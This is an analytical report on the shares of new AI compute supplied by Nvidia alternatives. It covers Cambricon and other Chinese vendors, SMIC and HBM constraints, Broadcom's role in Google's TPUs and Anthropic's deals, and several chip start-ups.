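Groq, Cerebras and Cambricon together supplied roughly half a per cent of new compute in 2025, and Groq accounted for about a third of that. Even if Foxconn delivers only a quarter of the forecast racks, Groq designs will supply about 0.7% of new compute, more than four times their estimated share in 2025. The share supplied by specialised vendors will still fall, because Groq's chips are now an Nvidia product.

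The drop reflects a real reduction in the number of independent companies buyers can choose from, because Nvidia now sets the price and production volume of the Groq 3. It is not good evidence that buyers have lost interest in chips that rely on SRAM. Leaving Groq out of both years would show whether the remaining specialised vendors are gaining ground.

The deal has less effect on the installed stock, where the share of Groq's earlier chips shrinks only as other companies add more compute.

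Earlier deals had different effects on the specialised share. Intel bought Habana Labs in December 2019, so Habana's Gaudi chips became Intel products and do not count as specialised supply. SoftBank bought the chip designer Graphcore in July 2024, but Graphcore's accelerators can still count because SoftBank is not one of the excluded companies. Nvidia licensed technology from Enfabrica and hired its chief executive in September 2025. That deal did not change the share because Enfabrica made chips for connecting accelerators.

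## China's smaller chip companies: unit, revenue and compute shares compared

US export controls and the Chinese government's own policies have made Nvidia's chips hard to buy in China, so smaller companies have won a much larger share of the market there than in most countries. Independent vendors such as Cambricon and MetaX supplied up to 9% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, or nearly 19% including the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu. But these companies' chips are weak by world standards, and the independent vendors probably supply less than 0.5% of the world's new compute.

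### Why Nvidia has lost ground in China

Jensen Huang, quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *China* (2026), said Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. The United States has tightened the controls in steps since October 2022, and in April 2025 it banned the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed for China. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, on condition that Chinese buyers use it only inside China. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. A company that obeys both rules cannot install an H200 anywhere. In its annual report, Nvidia says it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market.

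Chinese buyers have turned to local suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that many of the 60 executives surveyed at Chinese companies were evaluating accelerators from Hygon and Cambricon. In 2024 a single buyer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of Cambricon's revenue, but in 2025 four new companies joined its five largest customers. The average price of its main chip also rose by 26%. Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance had received a steep discount as the first large buyer, and that the H20 ban then left other companies with few alternatives.

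### How Nvidia can have both 34% and 8% of the market

The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). Bernstein measures the market in dollars. *The Economist* published Bernstein's estimates in July 2026, and 莊 (2026) summarised them for a Taiwanese news site.

| Vendor | Share of chips, first half of 2026 (IDC) | Revenue, 2026 (Bernstein) | Share of revenue |
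|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | $2.0 billion | 8% |
| Huawei | 28% | $12.1 billion | 50% |
| AMD | not given | $3.0 billion | 12% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | $1.2 billion | 5% |
| Cambricon | 5% | $2.1 billion | 9% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | $0.7 billion | 3% |
| Hygon | 3% | $2.0 billion | 8% |

The revenue shares below AMD's are calculations that assume a total market of about $24 billion, because Huawei's $12.1 billion is about half of that total.

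Counting chips for one share and dollars for the other cannot explain the gap between Nvidia's two shares. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in six months, or about 1.36 million a year. If that annual volume brought in $2.0 billion, the chips sold for an average of about $1,500 each. Nvidia charged $12,000 to $15,000 for an H20, which is more than Cambricon gets for its main chip. Nvidia's share should therefore be larger in dollars than in chips, not smaller, unless most of its chips were very cheap.

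The two estimates must cover different chips. Bernstein's 8% includes only shipments that comply with the export rules. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted. They may include B200s and B300s, which smugglers bring into China despite a US ban. Servers with B300s sell through unofficial channels for about $1 million each, according to 莊. Some of the 678,000 could also be cheaper cards, or chips that reached China before the latest restrictions and went into servers later.

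Smuggling is a plausible explanation for much of the gap, because Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in that half-year (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, 2026). In April, Epoch AI (2026) began including smuggled Nvidia chips in its figures for China.

Bernstein's 8% share for Nvidia is also a forecast for all of 2026 rather than a count. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reports that Bernstein predicted the same shares for Nvidia, Huawei and AMD in December 2025. Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to be 8% if governments blocked sales of the H200, but 30% to 35% if they allowed them, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*.

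The estimates for 2025 have a similar mismatch. According to a Chinese count cited by Tom's Hardware, 2.2 million Nvidia chips reached China that year, but Bernstein estimated Nvidia's revenue there at about $8.2 billion, or only about $3,700 per chip.

IDC's count is the better guide to how many chips Chinese companies received, while Bernstein's estimate is more useful for judging how much legal business the Chinese vendors have taken from Nvidia. Neither measures compute. The 678,000 Nvidia chips in IDC's count would provide about 100,000 H100e if they were all H20s and 1.7 million if they were all B300s.

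### Cambricon's output in 2025

Cambricon reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025. That number covers all its products, including edge chips, which are small, cheap processors for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI subtracts the edge chips in four steps:

1. Cambricon's reported growth rates imply that it sold 38,943 chips in 2024 and produced 25,042. Epoch AI takes the production figure as the number of Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI accelerator, and assumes that the other 13,901 chips sold were edge chips.
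2. Edge products earned 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan per chip.
3. Edge revenue fell to 3.39 million yuan in 2025. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
4. Subtracting these from the total leaves 117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 Siyuan 590s.

The first step is the weakest, because the production figure also covers all product lines and Cambricon could have sold chips in 2024 that it had made earlier. However, outside reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024 support the result. That is 80% of 25,042, close to the 79% of revenue that came from Cambricon's largest customer. The error would also be small, since the number of Siyuan 590s would rise by less than 7% even if Cambricon sold no edge chips in 2025.

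A Siyuan 590 can reportedly perform 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for an H100:

512 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.26 H100e

110,232 × 0.26 ≈ 29,000 H100e

This is 0.2% of the roughly 13.7 million H100e supplied worldwide in 2025, or close to 0.3% of Epoch AI's rounded minimum of 10 million.

The chip's specification is less certain than the number sold. A slide attributed to one of Cambricon's founders lists the chip's speed as 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 0.35 times that of an H100 at the same precision. At that ratio, Cambricon's output would be about 38,000 H100e, still less than 0.3% of 13.7 million.

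Huawei makes a useful comparison because its 2025 figures exist in all three units and do not depend on guesses about smuggling.

| 2025 | Cambricon | Huawei | Cambricon as a share of Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 110,000 | 800,000 | 14% |
| Revenue (Bernstein) | $0.8 billion | $8.2 billion | 10% |
| Compute | 29,000 H100e | 530,000 H100e | 5% |

Huawei's average chip provided about two and a half times as much compute as Cambricon's Siyuan 590 but cost far less than two and a half times as much. Cambricon's revenue of 6.48 billion yuan from data-centre products works out to about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) per chip, or $33,000 per H100e. The price per H100e is about $15,000 for Huawei, based on Bernstein's estimate, and about $17,000 for Nvidia's B300. Cambricon's share of revenue therefore overstates its share of compute, as Cerebras's does.

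### The target of 500,000 chips

Cambricon planned to deliver about 500,000 AI accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and newer Siyuan 690s, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Its 2025 sales were a reason for caution, at 17% below the total of about 142,000 units expected in TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* (2025).

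IDC's 5% share implies that Cambricon shipped about 100,000 chips in the first half of 2026, a fifth of the target. Global Times' *China’s ‘Nvidia alternative’ Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) supports that number, reporting Cambricon's revenue for the period as 5.996 billion yuan. That would be about 60,000 yuan per chip, almost the same as the average price in 2025.

IDC's figures are slightly inconsistent. IDC also reported that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon made 95% of the 1.016 million accelerators that were not graphics processors, or about 965,000 chips. The four companies' market shares imply at most about 923,000, even allowing for rounding. Cambricon could therefore have shipped somewhat more than 100,000 chips.

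The third quarter was disappointing. Revenue doubled from a year earlier to 3.53 billion yuan, but analysts had expected about 6.26 billion, as Lianhe Zaobao's *季度营收远低于预期 中国晶片制造商寒武纪产能受限拖累增长* (2026) reports. Cambricon kept its forecast of at least 13.5 billion yuan for the year. At the average price in 2025, the forecast corresponds to:

13.5 billion yuan ÷ 58,760 yuan ≈ 230,000 chips

That is less than half the target. To sell 500,000 chips for 13.5 billion yuan, Cambricon would have to charge an average of only 27,000 yuan per chip. It could get closer to 500,000 by selling many small, cheap chips, but these would add little compute.

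If all 230,000 chips are Siyuan 590s, they will provide about 60,000 H100e. The world may add about 34 million H100e in 2026, so Cambricon's share would be just under 0.2%. That is slightly less than in 2025 because Cambricon is roughly doubling its output while the market grows by a factor of 2.5. Even 500,000 Siyuan 590s would have given it only about 0.4%. The Siyuan 690 could raise these estimates if it is much more powerful, but TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that large-scale production might not start until the second half of 2026.

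Weak demand does not seem to be the reason for the shortfall. ByteDance alone has placed advance orders for 200,000 chips, according to a report in the Chinese magazine Caixin cited in 聯合新聞網's *寒武紀上半年賺人民幣逾21億元 營收增幅逐季放緩* (2026). Cambricon's gross margin also stayed near 55% in the first half of the year (Levi Li, 2026, *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges*), whereas a company short of buyers would probably have had to cut its prices.

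Cambricon held inventory worth 11.67 billion yuan at the end of September, more than its revenue for the first nine months (郑, 2026, *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收*). With a 55% margin, a chip that sells for 58,760 yuan costs about 26,000 yuan to make, so the inventory would amount to about 440,000 chips if it were all finished chips. But Cambricon missed its sales forecasts, which would be unlikely with that many chips ready to ship, so much of the inventory is probably memory, unfinished chips and other parts.

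### Cambricon's share of the Chinese market

Cambricon's share of the compute shipped in China depends mainly on which Nvidia chips IDC counted. The table assumes that Huawei's chips average 0.59 H100e, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 production, and that all other non-Nvidia chips match the Siyuan 590.

| Measure | Cambricon's share in China |
|---|---|
| Revenue, 2026 (Bernstein's forecast) | 9% |
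| Chips, first half of 2026 | 5% |
| Compute, if all the Nvidia chips were H20s | 4% |
| Compute, if all the Nvidia chips were B300s | 1% |

Bernstein's figure is the highest partly because it leaves out smuggled chips, which makes the whole market look smaller.

Cambricon's share of China's installed stock is at the low end of this range. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e, including foreign chips that Chinese companies rent through cloud services. Cambricon sold about 135,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024 and 2025 combined, which provide 35,000 H100e, or a little over 1% of that stock. ChinaTalk's 90% interval is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, which would put Cambricon's share between 0.7% and 2%.

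### The other vendors

Several of Cambricon's competitors are now listed companies, so their revenue is public. Moore Threads had revenue of 3.29 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to 郑. MetaX had about 2.8 billion, based on its forecast and on the third-quarter revenue of 1.5 billion yuan in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). Together, their revenue was about two-thirds of Cambricon's. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth* (2026) reports that Biren had revenue of $184 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. The available figures for Enflame show growth but not the size of its revenue. It expected first-half revenue to be between 3.6 and 3.9 times that of a year earlier.

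Shipment figures are available for fewer companies. The 2025 count cited by Tom's Hardware lists 116,000 chips from Cambricon, 66,000 from MetaX and 49,000 from Iluvatar. Another 133,000 came from vendors it does not name. Nearly all of those chips were probably Chinese, because without them the count falls short of the 1.65 million that Tom's Hardware attributes to Chinese vendors.

Some of these chips seem to be much smaller than Cambricon's. MetaX's reported growth implies revenue of about 1.24 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. If revenue continued at that rate for the rest of the year, its 66,000 chips sold for an average of about 25,000 yuan each, less than half the price of a Siyuan 590. Counting a MetaX chip as equal to a Cambricon chip would probably overstate MetaX's compute.

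Revenue is therefore a better basis for estimating what the independent vendors will supply in 2026. If Moore Threads and MetaX match their third-quarter revenue in the fourth quarter, and Biren matches its first-half revenue in the second half, the three would bring in about 11.6 billion yuan for the year. At Cambricon's price of about 226,000 yuan per H100e, this would pay for 51,000 H100e.

That method would not work for T-Head and Kunlunxin, whose parent companies are also major customers and do not have to pay market prices. For these two companies and Hygon, the table below uses twice IDC's chip count for the first half of the year and an assumed 0.26 H100e per chip.

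| Vendors included | Share of chips in China, 2025 | Estimated compute, 2026 | Share of the world's new compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 2.9% | 60,000 H100e | 0.2% |
| All independent vendors except Hygon | up to 9.1% | 111,000 H100e | 0.3% |
| The same, with T-Head and Kunlunxin | up to 18.6% | 226,000 H100e | 0.7% |
| The same, with Hygon | up to 20.7% | 257,000 H100e | 0.8% |

Including the two cloud-owned vendors doubles the Chinese total but adds less than half a percentage point to the world share. The 2026 estimates leave out Enflame, Iluvatar and smaller companies, so they are probably a little low. They are also too low if T-Head's chips are more powerful than Cambricon's.

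Hygon's revenue is the hardest to use. It was 14.95 billion yuan ($2.24 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026), but that includes sales of server processors. Bernstein's estimate of $2.0 billion for the year would mean about $17,000 per accelerator at IDC's shipment rate, twice what Cambricon charges. Either Hygon's accelerators are unusually expensive or the estimate includes other products.

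Shipment forecasts for all Chinese vendors, including Huawei, also differ by more than a factor of two. DIGITIMES expects them to ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, about 13% of the world market. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end AI chips in China to reach 5 million, with domestic vendors taking nearly 90% of the market. The two firms probably define "high-end" differently. DIGITIMES's 13% is also a share of units, so a Chinese chip counts the same as one of Nvidia's. If the 2.12 million chips were as powerful as Huawei's average chip, they would provide less than 4% of the world's new compute.

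### Manufacturing capacity and yields

Nearly all Chinese chip designers depend on the same manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), and the same production process. TrendForce lists Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Huawei as users of SMIC's N+2, which is roughly equivalent to TSMC's older 7 nm process. A large order from one company can leave less capacity for the others.

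Yield, the share of dies that work, matters as much as the number of wafers. Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20% for Cambricon's largest dies. If a wafer has room for 60 dies of this size and each accelerator needs one, SMIC would get 12 working dies from each wafer. It would then need about 19,000 wafers to make 230,000 accelerators, or about 42,000 to make 500,000. At a 40% yield, SMIC could make 460,000 accelerators from the same 19,000 wafers.

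Newer processes have not removed this limit. In December 2025 TrendForce put the yield of SMIC's N+3 and N+4 at around 20% and described N+2 as the most stable advanced process in China. According to Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia (2026), N+3 is now in mass production and Huawei uses it for its Ascend 950 chips. Huawei's move to N+3 could free some N+2 capacity for smaller companies. But N+2 and N+3 rely on the same older type of lithography machine, and export controls make it hard for SMIC to buy more equipment.

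SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when its factories ran at almost full capacity, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026). Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that will last until at least mid-2028.

### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be an even tighter limit than SMIC's capacity. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US export controls, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. After that, they will have to rely on Chinese production and smuggling.

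Epoch AI's model of Huawei's supply also shows how little Chinese-made HBM remains for everyone else. In 2026 the model allocates to Huawei 75% of the HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and all the output of the smaller XMC, which makes about a tenth as much. This is enough for about 240,000 Huawei chips with 96 gigabytes each:

Huawei's supply = 240,000 × 96 GB ≈ 23 million GB

CXMT's output = 23 million GB ÷ (0.75 + 0.10) ≈ 27 million GB

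Left for other designers = 27 million GB × 0.25 ≈ 6.8 million GB

That is enough for about 85,000 Siyuan 590 chips at 80 gigabytes each. Cambricon alone would need 18.4 million gigabytes for the 230,000 chips its revenue forecast implies, so it must be getting most of its memory from stockpiles or from abroad.

A 36-gigabyte stack of HBM3e, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, costs more than $4,000 on the grey market, compared with about $500 before the shortage, according to Morgan Stanley findings reported in Báo Mới's *Các nhà sản xuất chip AI Trung Quốc lần đầu báo có lãi* (2026). At that price, 80 gigabytes would cost about $8,900, more than Cambricon charged for a whole Siyuan 590 in 2025. Cambricon's 55% margin in the first half of 2026 suggests that it was still using much cheaper memory. Moore Threads' gross margin fell by more than eight percentage points in the first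 nine months of 2026, partly because it was stocking up on expensive components.

Chinese HBM production should grow quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. But CXMT did not mention any progress on HBM when it published its results in August, according to Business Standard's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's sales soar almost 10-fold amid memory crunch* (2026). Chip designers could use ordinary memory instead of HBM, as Huawei apparently does in one version of the Ascend 950, but the chips would then generate text more slowly.

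Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers to meet 39% of the country's demand for AI chips in 2026 and more than 100% in 2028. Epoch AI's model implies much less compute. In that model, Huawei gets just under 1 million H100e from Chinese-made HBM in 2028, and 35% of CXMT's output is left for other designers. If those designers get as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei does, they could together supply about 450,000 H100e, about 1/200 of what Nvidia would produce that year.

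## Broadcom and the chips made for AI laboratories

Broadcom shipped far more AI compute in a single quarter of 2026 than Cerebras, Groq and Cambricon together supplied in all of 2025. Most of it was in TPUs, which Google designs, so Broadcom's share as an independent supplier depends on whether they are counted as its chips or Google's. Broadcom alone supplies about a fifth of the world's new compute if TPUs are counted as its own. Otherwise, companies outside the large clouds, excluding Nvidia and AMD, supply only a few per cent in total.

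### Who does the work and who earns the money

Google sets the TPU's architecture. Broadcom handles the physical design, contributes its own circuits for moving data on and off the chip, and handles the orders with TSMC, the foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs).

Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for each TPU v7, and that about $5,000 of this goes to TSMC, the memory makers and other suppliers. The other $7,000 is Broadcom's gross profit, which has to cover its engineering costs. Even with this margin, Google pays about $5,200 per H100-equivalent of compute, while buyers of Nvidia's B300 pay about $17,000.

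Amazon owns a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and buys outside help with its Trainium chips from Marvell and Alchip. That work is reportedly much less lucrative for them than the TPU is for Broadcom. Besides Broadcom, Google works with the Taiwanese company MediaTek. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes the TPU v7, also called Ironwood, as a joint development with Broadcom and MediaTek, whereas Epoch AI names only Broadcom.

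### Accelerators and networking in Broadcom's revenue

Broadcom (2026) reported AI semiconductor revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August, more than three times the figure a year earlier. It expected $21.7 billion for the following quarter. These totals include networking products, such as the switches and lasers that connect accelerators. On the results call, transcribed in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, chief executive Hock Tan said that custom accelerators made up 73% of the revenue:

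accelerators = 0.73 × $16.7 billion ≈ $12.2 billion

networking = 0.27 × $16.7 billion ≈ $4.5 billion

Only the first figure is relevant to Broadcom's share of compute. Broadcom also sells its switches to companies that do not use its accelerators, so some of the networking revenue comes from clusters built with other vendors' chips.

The mix of accelerators and networking also changes from quarter to quarter. Networking had been close to 40% of AI revenue in the previous quarter, and Tan expected it to settle nearer 30%, according to MarketBeat. Accelerator revenue therefore rose by nearly 90%, from about $6.5 billion to $12.2 billion, while total AI revenue rose by 54%.

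That increase fits Epoch AI's estimate that TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. At $12,000 each, the roughly 800,000 TPUs in the estimate would have cost $9.6 billion, or 79% of Broadcom's accelerator revenue. HSBC had forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. The match is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI bases its TPU estimates on Broadcom's revenue.

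Turning 2 million H100e into a share requires a world total. Epoch AI's count for the last quarter of 2025 was about 4.5 million H100e, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Three quarters later, the total would be:

4.5 million × 2.5^0.75 ≈ 9.0 million H100e

TPUs would then make up about 22% of new compute. If the estimate refers to Broadcom's financial quarter, which ended two months before the calendar quarter, the world total was smaller and the share was about 26%. But the same method gives only 14% for the second quarter, so a single strong quarter could exaggerate the trend. The two quarters average about 19%.

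Even if every TPU were credited to Broadcom, it would not be a specialised vendor as defined here. Accelerators brought in about 41% of its $29.6 billion revenue, and infrastructure software brought in another 30%. If Broadcom meets its forecasts, accelerators could provide more than half of its revenue by its 2028 financial year, but the chips would still be its customers' designs.

### What has shipped and what is planned

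Broadcom has six customers for custom accelerators. On the September call, Tan gave details for four of them.

| Customer | Shipments by early August 2026 | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU v7 in high volume; first production shipments of TPU 8i | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year for several years |
| Anthropic | TPU v7 in high volume | 1 GW in 2026, 5 GW in 2027, another 10 GW in 2028 |
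| OpenAI | First shipments of Jalapeño | 1.3 GW in 2027, over 5 GW in 2028 |
| Meta | None listed for the quarter | Production shipments of a new MTIA chip by November 2026; 3 GW through 2028 |

Anthropic's purchases have grown quickly. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least one million TPUs, which Anthropic and Google confirmed in October 2025. *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025) reports that Anthropic was identified in December 2025 as the unnamed customer behind a $10 billion order with Broadcom for racks of TPU v7s, and that it had by then ordered another $11 billion worth. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of capacity from 2027. Broadcom put its part at about 3.5 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*.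 By September, Tan was forecasting 5 GW for 2027 alone.

Google's 2025 agreement with Anthropic covered up to a million TPUs and over a gigawatt of capacity, which suggests that a gigawatt powers roughly a million TPU v7s, or 2.3 million H100e. At that rate, Anthropic's 5 GW of TPUs would provide 11.5 million H100e, about 13% of the roughly 86 million that the market may add in 2027. The share would be higher if the TPU 8i provides more compute per watt.

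OpenAI's own chip is at an earlier stage. If Tan was referring to facility power, the 1.3 GW planned for one year would run about 1.1 million Jalapeño chips at 1.18 kilowatts each. That 1.3 GW is more than the 750 MW that OpenAI ordered from Cerebras for 2026 to 2028. OpenAI's second chip is nearly ready to go to the foundry for its first production run, and a third is in development.

Some of this capacity will probably enter service late. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon added up the plans on the call and got roughly 10 GW for 2027 and 20 GW for 2028. Tan accepted the total as a measure of demand but expected somewhat less to enter service in that period, because data centres have to be ready first. He was more confident about revenue, which Broadcom expects to reach $115 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*,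 he said "We can ship significantly more" but was unsure that customers could install the chips on time.

The financing for Anthropic's first gigawatt also points to a slower schedule. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and they expect to have paid out about $24 billion, or 70% of the total, by summer 2027. Part of the gigawatt that Tan assigned to 2026 may therefore not arrive until the second half of 2027.

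Anthropic has contracts for only part of the later capacity. It has signed equipment leases with Broadcom worth $161 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner*. If each gigawatt of racks costs about $35 billion, as the first did, the leases would cover less than 5 GW of the 16 GW in Tan's outlook. Later racks could be cheaper, but much of the outlook for 2028 is still a forecast.

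By Rasgon's arithmetic, Broadcom's expected revenue comes to $11 billion to $12 billion per planned gigawatt, about a third of the debt raised for Anthropic's first racks. Either much of the money for those racks goes to other suppliers, or Broadcom expects to deliver far fewer gigawatts in those two years than the plans add up to. Converting its revenue forecasts directly into compute would therefore be risky.

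### The case for crediting Google

Epoch AI credits TPUs to Google because Google designs them and they run in its infrastructure. Counts of other chips follow the same logic. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, but they are counted as Nvidia's because Nvidia decides what they can do and who can buy them. Google has the same control over the TPU, and it decided to start selling TPU systems to outside customers.

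Buyers of TPUs also depend on Google after the sale. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA argued that TPUs would be harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's processors because they serve a narrower group of users, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Broadcom could not easily take its TPU business elsewhere, but Google has given some of the work on future TPUs to MediaTek.

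One of Epoch AI's two reasons is becoming weaker, however, because more and more TPUs will run outside Google's own infrastructure. The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo estimates that Anthropic will seek about 14 million TPUs over 2028 and 2029 and OpenAI about 12 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. Kuo expects total shipments of 30 million to 33 million in those two years. If both laboratories received all the TPUs they sought, they would take about four-fifths of the supply or more, and the TPU would no longer be mainly an in-house cloud chip. Google would still design the TPU, but it would be more like Nvidia, which designs chips to sell to others.

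### The case for crediting Broadcom

Broadcom secures the scarce inputs for Google's TPUs, including leading-edge wafers, memory and the substrates on which chips sit. It plans to open its own substrate plant in Singapore in its 2027 financial year. Verdict reports that it has also agreed to supply networking and other parts for Google's AI racks through 2031. If Broadcom failed to get enough wafers or substrates, Google could not produce most of its TPUs.

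Broadcom also deals directly with Anthropic. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes Broadcom's April filing, which describes capacity that Anthropic "will access through Broadcom". Anthropic ordered complete racks from Broadcom, and its leases depend on Broadcom's guarantees.

Those guarantees expose Broadcom to large losses. If Anthropic stops paying for its first gigawatt, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and may owe lenders up to $29 billion. In October 2026 it accepted a further potential liability of about $43 billion on a $63 billion deal for equipment that will start to arrive in 2027. Together, these potential liabilities total about $72 billion, more than the $58 billion of AI revenue Broadcom expected for its 2026 financial year. Broadcom will also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its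 lease payments, an arrangement that Anthropic's prospectus lists as a potential source of conflicts of interest (Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). A contractor would rarely take such risks for a customer's customer. But Google also takes some of the risk by guaranteeing part of the rent on the data centres that will house Anthropic's racks.

### What the choice does to the shares

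The table applies both rules to Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025, the latest with a full breakdown by designer.

| Supplier | Share if the designer gets the credit | Share if the design partner gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Google and Amazon | 26.5% | 0% |
| Broadcom | 0% | 21.6% |
| Marvell and Alchip | 0% | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Excluding Nvidia and AMD, companies outside the large clouds supply about 3% of new compute under the first rule and 29% under the second. Specialised vendors would add roughly half a percentage point to either figure. The second rule overstates the contribution of Marvell and Alchip, since Amazon does much of the work on Trainium itself.

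One compromise is to credit Broadcom only with the TPUs it supplies to Anthropic, and Google with the rest. If Anthropic's whole first gigawatt arrived in 2026, Broadcom would have about 7% of the 34 million H100e that the world may add that year. But this compromise is hard to apply consistently. Tom's Hardware places Anthropic's 2026 gigawatt under Anthropic's agreement with Google Cloud, while Tan describes what is apparently the same gigawatt as one Broadcom is deploying.

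Crediting the designer is the better rule for counting compute because it applies equally to Google and Nvidia and avoids deciding how much engineering makes a contractor the real supplier. But it can mislead about how many companies the supply depends on, because it would list Google, OpenAI and Meta as separate sources when all three rely on Broadcom.

### Many firms or a second large one

So far, the shift away from Nvidia has mostly been to one other large source. In the last quarter of 2025, TPUs made up 63% of the compute supplied by companies other than Nvidia, while AMD and Amazon each made up less than 15%. Supply is concentrated whether TPUs are counted as Google's or Broadcom's.

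TPUs will probably keep a similar share of the whole market in 2027. Kuo expects 8 million to 9 million of them to ship that year. If each provides 2.5 H100e, the average in Epoch AI's latest estimate, they would add 20 million to 23 million H100e, or about a quarter of the new compute.

The number of designs is growing faster than the number of companies that can bring them to production. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* forecasts that custom chips for AI servers will outsell data-centre graphics processors by 2028, with more than 15 million shipped that year. The market would probably remain concentrated among a few design partners, since Kuo forecasts 14 million to 15 million TPUs alone in 2028, and Broadcom also expects to supply over 5 GW of OpenAI's chips that year.

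MediaTek is the company most likely to take TPU work from Broadcom. It began developing its next-generation version, the v8t, before Broadcom began the 8i, but Broadcom shipped first. Tan cited this as proof that the work is hard, though he has an obvious interest in discouraging Google from switching. Morgan Stanley's packaging forecast supports his view for now, since it gives Broadcom about seven times as many CoWoS wafers as MediaTek in 2026. If MediaTek catches up, the TPU will have a second design partner, but Google will still be its only designer and TSMC its main manufacturer.

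## Start-ups and missed sales targets

Most start-ups have to look for buyers after paying for a chip's design, whereas Broadcom's customers commit before the chip is finished. Independent start-ups outside China, excluding Cerebras, will probably supply between 0.1% and 0.4% of the world's new compute in 2026. Five of them publish enough for a rough estimate: Etched, SambaNova and Tenstorrent in the United States, and FuriosaAI and Rebellions in South Korea. Epoch AI's sales database covers none of the five.

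Together they raised about $4.9 billion in 2026, yet their funding announcements give no totals for chips delivered.

| Company | Latest valuation | Closest figure to a sales volume | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etched | $21 billion | More than $1 billion in contracts | Racks delivered, delivery dates |
| SambaNova | $11 billion | 10,000 chips in one partner's initial plan | Revenue, shipments |
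| Tenstorrent | $6.2 billion | More than 120 systems at one customer | Total revenue, shipments |
| FuriosaAI | $2.9 billion | 20,000 cards planned for 2026 | Cards delivered, revenue from them |
| Rebellions | $2.3 billion | Revenue target of 90 billion won | Chips sold |

### From a working chip to installed compute

The foundry first makes a small batch of samples of a new chip. The designer then needs software that runs customers' models, customers willing to test and order the chip, wafers and memory for volume production, finished servers or racks, and a data centre with enough power.

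Software held back Rebellions' first chip, the Atom. SK Telecom uses it for an AI assistant, but ZDNet Korea's *'AI 추론칩' 강자 리벨리온, 글로벌 실전 테스트 돌입* reports complaints that it performs worse in service than expected. Developers need complicated manual optimisation to get near its peak speed, while Nvidia's software automates much of this work.

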